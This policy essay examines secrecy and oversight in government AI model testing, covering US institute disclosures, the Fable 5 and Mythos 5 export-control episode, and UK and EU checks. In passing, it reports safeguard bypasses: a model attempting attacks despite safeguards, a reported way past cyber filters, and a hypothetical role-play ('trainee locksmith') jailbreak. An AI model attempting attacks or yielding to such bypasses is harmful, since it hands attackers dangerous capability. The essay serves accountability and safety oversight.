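The assessment also shows why readers need results with and without safeguards. The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards off. They noted that the public versions have them on, but gave no figure for how well those safeguards work. For Kimi K3, they reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A reader therefore knows that the American models are much more capable, but not how much of that capability a criminal could use.

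The two governments named the model whose safeguards failed to prevent attacks, and did so just before anyone could download it. They didn't name the models that attackers can reach only through a company's safeguards. Fear of helping attackers doesn't explain this pattern very well. Neither institute gave a reason, but confidentiality terms in the companies' agreements could explain it, and so could a wish to avoid embarrassing the companies.

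### The framework that stayed unpublished

The voluntary framework for reviewing models was ready by its August 1 deadline. The June order classifies the cyber benchmark, but does not classify the framework or require anyone to publish it. An official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, that the administration would not "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Allied governments did not know the details either, or whether any of them could become "trusted partners" with early access.

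The official's remark establishes that the government may keep the framework private, but gives no reason to. There is a reasonable case for hiding the exact cyber threshold, because a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below it. But that threshold belongs to the classified benchmark. Publishing the confidentiality rules and the steps of a review would help an attacker very little, and agencies could black out any passages on physical security.

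Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, which companies were covered or who the trusted partners were. Cato is normally hostile to regulation, but it had reason to want more disclosure here, because companies can't easily object to rules they haven't read.

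The secrecy may also be unfair to smaller developers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) feared that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start. The administration said it was talking to many more companies than the three largest, which partly answers this objection, but a published document would reach every company.

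Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, made a broader demand in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), calling for regular checks against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Anyone can repeat a test that uses a public benchmark, such as ExploitBench. But developers can also train on public benchmarks, and publishing a test of weapons skills would itself be dangerous. Taylor's proposal therefore suits some cyber tests and most of the testing method, but not the questions in a biological test.

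On August 13, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, also asked the Commerce Secretary to justify three reported actions: removing two CAISI directors, taking down documents about its testing agreements, and blocking its reports. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had instructed it in its AI plan to publish them "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, covered only hacking.

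A lawsuit produced a little more information in September, when the government released 132 pages of records to the Protect Democracy Project. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the framework was only "very partly" revealed. Cairncross's office later wrote to the nonprofit declining to produce key documents, according to The Information.

### Has publication resumed?

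Publication has resumed only in part, and for Chinese models. The Kimi K3 assessment names two of them. There is no sign that CAISI, now called CAISSI, has published a misuse result for a named American model since the June instruction. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center had stopped publishing its research. Given the July assessment, that is slightly overstated, but it fairly describes the center's work on American models.

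On November 24, the center published NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, and invited comments until February 22. The draft is welcome because outsiders can again criticise the government's methods before they become final. But it is written for people who run tests and gives no results for any model.

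### What Britain publishes and Europe requires

The UK's AI Security Institute names the models it tests, including American ones. In its December post on Kimi K3.1 Pro, it compared the model with Claude Mythos 5, noted that Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model, and reported that neither model completed the hardest range. It has also published an account of its own testing accident in July.

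The institute's disclosures are still uneven. Martin noticed that it gave the cost of a successful attack for Kimi K3.1 Pro but not for Mythos 5, so readers can't compare the two. The institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, so it has a reason to be careful about what it publishes about their products. It also can't report the decision that followed a test unless the developer reveals it. No law requires the institute to publish anything, so a future government could stop its reports as easily as the American one stopped CAISI's.

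The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to send the AI Office a detailed report on each covered model's risks and safeguards. They must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but developers may remove anything that would weaken their protections or expose commercial secrets. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

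This resembles the division that Bowen and colleagues recommend, with fuller disclosure to officials than to the public. The public part is much weaker than STREAM, because a company could describe its results in general terms without giving any scores. But the Code will still apply if a developer would prefer to say nothing, and the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report. Britain currently gives the public better information than Europe does, but with a weaker guarantee that there will be any. A British rule requiring the institute to publish a short notice for every model it tests would combine better information with a stronger guarantee.

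### One finding for four audiences

Once the Lock Institute has finished testing Heron, its public notice could read:

> We tested Heron for 20 working days before its release, using an unrestricted version and the version now on sale. Beginners with the unrestricted version opened a common lock about five times as often as those with a search engine. The true ratio probably lies between 2 and 13. Our best estimate is above the threshold of 3, so the developer had to show that its safeguards worked. They failed within a day, but after repairs they held for several days, and the developer then released the model. We have withheld our questions, two ways past the safeguards, and one other finding until the people who can act on it have done so.

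A legislative committee whose members have security clearance needs to know what the danger consists of and whether anyone is dealing with it:

> Most of the gain came from choosing the right tool. Police know of one gang that would benefit. Heron also found a flaw in the lock itself, and the manufacturer expects to have a replacement in March. The developer wanted to launch on the original date, but agreed when we recommended a two-week delay for repairs. Members may inspect the full record at our office.

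The developer needs enough detail to make the repair, but not the questions:

> When we posed as a trainee locksmith, the model gave full instructions in seven of ten attempts. We attach the exact wording and all ten answers. Once you had fixed this, a second approach succeeded after 40 hours, and we attach that too. The unrestricted version is above the threshold. We are keeping the trial questions and the volunteers' transcripts because we will use the same tasks on your next model.

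The archive holds everything:

> The confidential file contains identifiers for both versions of Heron, all questions, answers and marking sheets, and each volunteer's result. It also contains the threshold, with the date we chose it and our reasons, and every draft of the public notice, with the changes the developer requested and our replies. It lists everyone who has had access and gives a date for reviewing whether each item still needs to be secret.

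The four texts differ in detail, but no figure changes between them, and the public notice doesn't make the result sound milder than it was. Anyone with access to the archive can check this. A notice that said "Heron's safeguards held for several days" and left out the first failure would have been true, but it would have given the public an impression that contradicted what the committee learned.

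Legislators already publish in layers like this. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models with five public findings, a set of recommendations and two public annexes. A third annex is classified, but the contents page lists it, so the public at least knows it exists.

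## Who checks the evaluators?

The Lock Institute's public notice about Heron is reliable only if the confidential file behind it is sound. Readers can't see that file, so someone has to check it for them. The checker needs access to the file, enough skill to understand it and no reason to protect the Institute.

### Four ways to fail the public

An evaluator can make honest mistakes. The Institute might use a bad answer key for Heron, or never notice that its practice lock is stiffer than a real one. The best remedy is a second evaluator who repeats part of the test before seeing the first one's results. The second evaluator should also write some of its own questions, so that it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. The two can compare findings in private and tell the public only whether they agreed.

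Capture by industry is harder to spot, because a captured evaluator doesn't have to falsify anything, and repeating the test might well give the same result. Colleagues are most likely to notice, and they need a safe way to report it. As the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October showed, staff take a risk when nobody has agreed beforehand whom they may talk to. An auditor should also be able to read the contracts, payment records and drafts of the public notice.

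Politicians may press an evaluator to clear a model they like, or to condemn one from a company they dislike. An investigator inside the same department probably works for whoever applied the pressure. Courts, inspectors general (watchdogs inside US agencies who also report to Congress) and legislators with security clearances are better placed to investigate, provided the records survive. If the Institute dates and locks its finding before any minister sees it, an investigator can later compare it with what the minister announced.

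An agency may keep a document secret because it describes a weapon or because it would embarrass someone, and outsiders can't tell which. American classification rules have long prohibited classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but only someone who has read the document can tell whether the agency followed those rules.

Most of the possible checks exist in some form, though legislators designed few of them with AI testing in mind.

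| Check | What it catches best | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators with clearances | Political pressure | Intelligence committees | Intelligence and Security Committee, mainly for the spy agencies | No committee with routine access |
| Public auditors | Waste and careless procedure | Government Accountability Office | National Audit Office | Court of Auditors |
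| Inspector general | Altered or buried findings | One each at the NSA and the Commerce Department | No close equivalent | Ombudsman, for maladministration |
| Courts | Unlawful decisions | Yes, but narrowly for export controls | Yes | Yes, with full review of fines |
| Second evaluator | Technical error | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Whistleblower channels | Capture and altered findings | For federal staff, including those who handle secrets | Weak for people bound by official secrets law | Mainly for reporting companies |
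| Later release of records | Anything, but late | Usually after 25 years | Usually after 20 | Usually after 30 |

A judge or an auditor can discover that the Institute lost a file or changed a conclusion, but probably wouldn't notice that the practice lock was too stiff. Only another tester is likely to notice that, and none of the three systems requires one. The dates for releasing records suit diplomatic archives much better than test records for AI models, which companies replace within months. An evaluator could instead release most of a file a year after the developer withdraws the model, and withhold only what is still dangerous.

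### What American law leaves unchecked

Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified cyber benchmark, includes a standard clause, Section 5(c), stating that the order does not "create any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law". If the NSA kept Heron for 50 days instead of 30, or designated it a covered frontier model without consulting the officials the order names, the developer could not sue the agency for breaking the order. It could still sue under a statute, the Constitution or a contract, so a careful developer would get the promises of confidentiality in a signed agreement before handing anything over.

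In Tech Policy Press in June, Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, listed other safeguards missing from the order. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. She also saw no way to get the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. She contrasted this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which all involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine.

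Hickok's list is right about the order but slightly understates the oversight available outside it. Congress can ask the GAO to audit the process whether or not the order mentions it. A separate law also requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. But the administration might argue that testing a commercial model isn't an intelligence activity, and most of the committees that write AI legislation are not intelligence committees. Congress could settle the question by requiring a yearly classified report on every model tested, with a public summary.

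The Freedom of Information Act still applies, and anyone can sue an agency that refuses their request. But agencies may withhold properly classified records and commercial information that a company gave them in confidence. Another law lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities. Together, these rules probably let the government withhold Heron's test questions, its design and most of its results. A judge can inspect the records privately and order an agency to release any harmless parts, though judges seldom overrule an agency on what would endanger national security.

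Another exemption covers internal advice and drafts for up to 25 years. Those are the records most likely to show that an official asked the testers to change a finding.

Inspectors general can see much more because they don't need to wait for an agency to release anything. But President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the required notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. An inspector general who expects to be fired for an unwelcome report is a weaker check than Congress intended.

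The government's original testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States has relied for years on the goodwill of the people doing the testing, and in June 2026 the public learned little about a major decision under this arrangement.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: eighteen days in June

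On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had its cyber filters lifted and went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

Evaluators did a good deal of testing before the launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that outside participants in a reward programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, and that the outside red teams Anthropic engaged had not found one either. The UK AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a short first round of testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government also helped test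 the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before it went offline.

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

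The government contacted Anthropic the next day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5, while a source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

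On June 26 Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

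#### Who decided, and on what authority?

Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a contest for influence. It names Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former White House AI adviser David Sacks, along with several business leaders, and suggests Lutnick mattered less. Politico's list of officials in the early discussions, which Transformer repeats, does not include CAISI's director, Chris Fall. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

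Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave a different account to a House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

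Kessler and Transformer could both be right if CAISI assessed the model and other people then decided what to do about it. But nobody has published what CAISI had concluded by June 12. An inspector general could find out quickly by asking for every assessment that existed before Lutnick signed the letter and checking whether any recommended what he did.

The legal basis for the letter was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on exports for military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule concerns users connected to specified countries, while the letter covered every foreign national. It also questions whether using a model online counts as exporting it, since users receive the model's answers but never its weights. The government's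 best reply is that someone who collects enough answers can use them to train a copy.

#### Four explanations for the same letter

Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a serious gap in the safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to We Got This Covered, a White House official told Politico that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tried the one attack demonstration from Amazon's report on eight other models, including several much weaker ones, and that all eight could produce it.

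*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The source did not explain how the government knew this, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised it with the company.

According to Herrera and Nolan's summary, The Washington Post traced the decision to an earlier loss of trust. The government had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly asking for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to make a decision they already wanted.

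Some observers suspected a political motive because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Sacks denied any connection. The origin of the Amazon tests is also uncertain. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which is hard to reconcile with the account of a chance remark on a call.

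Several of these explanations may be partly true. The evidence for a technical reason is weaker than a decision of this size calls for, because the government has not released any. As of June 15, it had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The public learned the letter's wording when Bloomberg printed it on June 16. Nearly all the technical detail came from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake.

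Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If accurate, this is striking, because the model with the old safeguards was supposedly too dangerous for foreigners to use. A very strong set of safeguards can still have one bad gap, so CAISI's opinion doesn't prove that the controls were unnecessary. Officials had stopped CAISI's public reports that month, so the public heard the government evaluator's opinion only from the company it had evaluated.

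#### Which checks worked?

A second evaluator could have settled much of the technical argument. The UK institute knew the model and had made progress against its safeguards, but the ban on foreign users cut off this kind of outside help. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the limits on foreign safety institutes' access because they lead to a loss of evidence and trusted cooperation. An emergency order could easily exempt evaluators.

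The courts were too slow to check the directive. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel it, The Next Web (2026) reported. The government withdrew the controls a week later. Courts often dismiss a case when there is nothing left to cancel, although Lutnick's warning that he could reimpose the controls gives a challenger some argument against dismissal. Export-control law also rules out most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency's decision in court, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

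Anthropic chose to negotiate, though it is willing to sue the government. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic asked a federal appeals court to review the Pentagon's separate designation. A federal judge found the government's action in that dispute an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). But a company whose best product is offline will usually choose a quick settlement over a slow court victory, and a settlement leaves no ruling for the next company to rely on.

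Congress did a little better. The July hearing established on the record that there had been no interagency review. Kessler also said there that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. But members questioned him only after the controls had ended, and in public, where he could decline to confirm details. They would have learned more in a closed session with CAISI's written assessment in front of them.

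Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The R Street Institute, which favours limited regulation, argues that the directive amounted to the mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed, and that it involved less process than the voluntary framework. Both criticisms of the procedure seem right, even if officials judged the danger correctly.

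A common severity scale would at least make decisions easier to compare. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A government that used such a scale could publish the four scores without revealing how the bypass works, and a second evaluator could check them. Developers should not have the final say over the scale, since they would prefer one that rates few problems as severe.

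### CAISI's short-lived directors

The people in charge of CAISI's tests had little job security. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been an Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reported that the removal was partly due to the administration's hostility towards the company. A legitimate concern about his appointment would have been that a former employee might go easy on Anthropic. The usual remedy is to keep such a person out of decisions about the former employer, and officials could have arranged that before hiring him.

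His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (24matins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

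Burns's removal is good evidence that the White House can dismiss the country's chief AI tester whenever it likes. Fall's resignation is much weaker evidence, because people leave jobs for many reasons. In the August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna said Fall had resigned, then cited reports that the White House had ousted both men, without reconciling the two accounts.

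Nothing public shows that either departure changed a test result. But Fall's staff were testing Fable 5 while the White House was deciding what to do about its developer, and they knew what had happened to the last director. A fixed term, with removal only for stated misconduct, would let a director report an unwelcome finding without expecting to lose the job. The NSA director, who decides which models are covered, has no more job security. The Brennan Center describes a politically motivated purge of the agency's leadership in 2025.

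### Britain's gap and Europe's courts

The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The House of Commons committee for that department can summon witnesses and ask for documents, but its members don't routinely see classified material. The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, does see it and oversees the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre. But the institute is outside that committee's core remit. This leaves a gap in Parliament's oversight of the institute's most secret work, such as testing a model against classified knowledge of weapons. An agreement between the government and the Intelligence and Security Committee could close the gap.

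The National Audit Office can examine the institute's spending and see its records. Freedom-of-information requests are less useful, because British law completely exempts material that comes from the intelligence agencies or relates to them. Courts can review the institute's decisions, but it makes few that anyone could challenge, since it doesn't license or ban models. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the party who can't see it. A special advocate could do the same for a developer facing a classified test result.

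The scientific panel is the closest thing the EU has to a standing technical critic, and its alerts can prompt the AI Office to test a model. The Commission chooses the panel's members, and the panel can't overrule it. The panel may also be a poor judge of tests prompted by its own alerts.

The EU's courts have more power. Suppose the Commission restricts sales of Heron after an outside evaluator's tests. The developer has about two months to ask the General Court to annul the decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges would give the Commission some leeway on technical questions, but would check that its evidence was accurate, complete and able to support its conclusion. They can also cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The restriction normally stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

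Courts mostly hear from companies that think a regulator has been too strict. If the Commission had wrongly decided that Heron was safe, a cyclist worried about their bicycle would probably have no right to sue. It would be up to the European Parliament, the Court of Auditors and the Ombudsman to respond if the Commission was too lenient, and none of them can order a new test. The Commission has not yet announced any test under the Act, so these checks are untried.

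### A judge who inspects spies

Britain already has an official who inspects secret work and reports on it in public. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a post created by the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, oversees how intelligence agencies, police and other public bodies use powers such as intercepting messages. The commissioner must be a serving or former senior judge, and leading judges must join in recommending the appointment. The term is three years, and the prime minister can't end it early without a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a criminal sentence.

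For the most intrusive powers, a minister approves a warrant, and then the commissioner or another judge in the same office reviews whether it is necessary and proportionate. Inspectors later visit the agencies and read samples of their records. The law requires officials to give them whatever documents and technical access they need. It also lets people give information to the commissioner without breaching a duty of confidence. Each year the commissioner reports on how agencies used their powers and what went wrong. The prime minister must publish the report but can, after consulting the commissioner, remove passages that would harm national security.

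The record is mixed. In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had been handling intercepted data unlawfully. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance found serious failings going back to late 2014. Inspectors hadn't discovered the problem before MI5 eventually reported it. They can miss a great deal if they rely on an agency's description of its own computers. The public learned many of the details because the campaign group Liberty had gone to court.

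The protected term and the right to see everything would carry over well to AI testing. A director removed after four days could not have been an independent check, but a commissioner with similar protection could have asked CAISI for its assessment of Fable 5 on the day Lutnick sent his letter. The public report would carry over too. Without giving thieves any useful information, a commissioner who had read the Lock Institute's files could write that the public notices matched the evidence in 13 of 14 cases, that the Institute had corrected the other one, and that a minister's office had once asked for softer wording and the Institute had refused.

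Sampling works for agencies that produce thousands of warrants, but it would not work for an evaluator that may run only 40 tests, roughly CAISI's total by May. If the evaluator had hidden bad results in three of them, an inspector who read four files at random would have a 28% chance of finding at least one, and an inspector who read ten would have a 59% chance. The commissioner would have to read all 40, which a small team could manage. Statistics would also be less anonymous, because there are only about five frontier developers and readers could often guess which company "one developer" was.

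Judges are better trained to decide questions of law than to assess laboratory trials. The commissioner has a panel of technical advisers, and a version for AI would rely on such advisers much more heavily and give them the power to order a repeat of any test. Approval in advance would be harder to copy, because a judge who reviews a warrant applies a legal standard that Parliament wrote, and Parliament has not said how dangerous a model must be before someone should stop its launch.

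The commissioner's powers also work only on public bodies that are required to answer inspectors. A developer that voluntarily lends the institute a model might object to inspectors seeing it too, and the powers would not cover a private evaluator in California. Parliament could make inspection a condition of any secret test that the institute runs, and governments elsewhere could require it in evaluators' licences.

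The published reports often appear more than a year after the period they cover. By then, several newer models would have replaced Heron. Within perhaps 60 days of each launch, an AI commissioner would need to publish a short statement on whether the public notice matched the file, and leave the longer account for the annual report.
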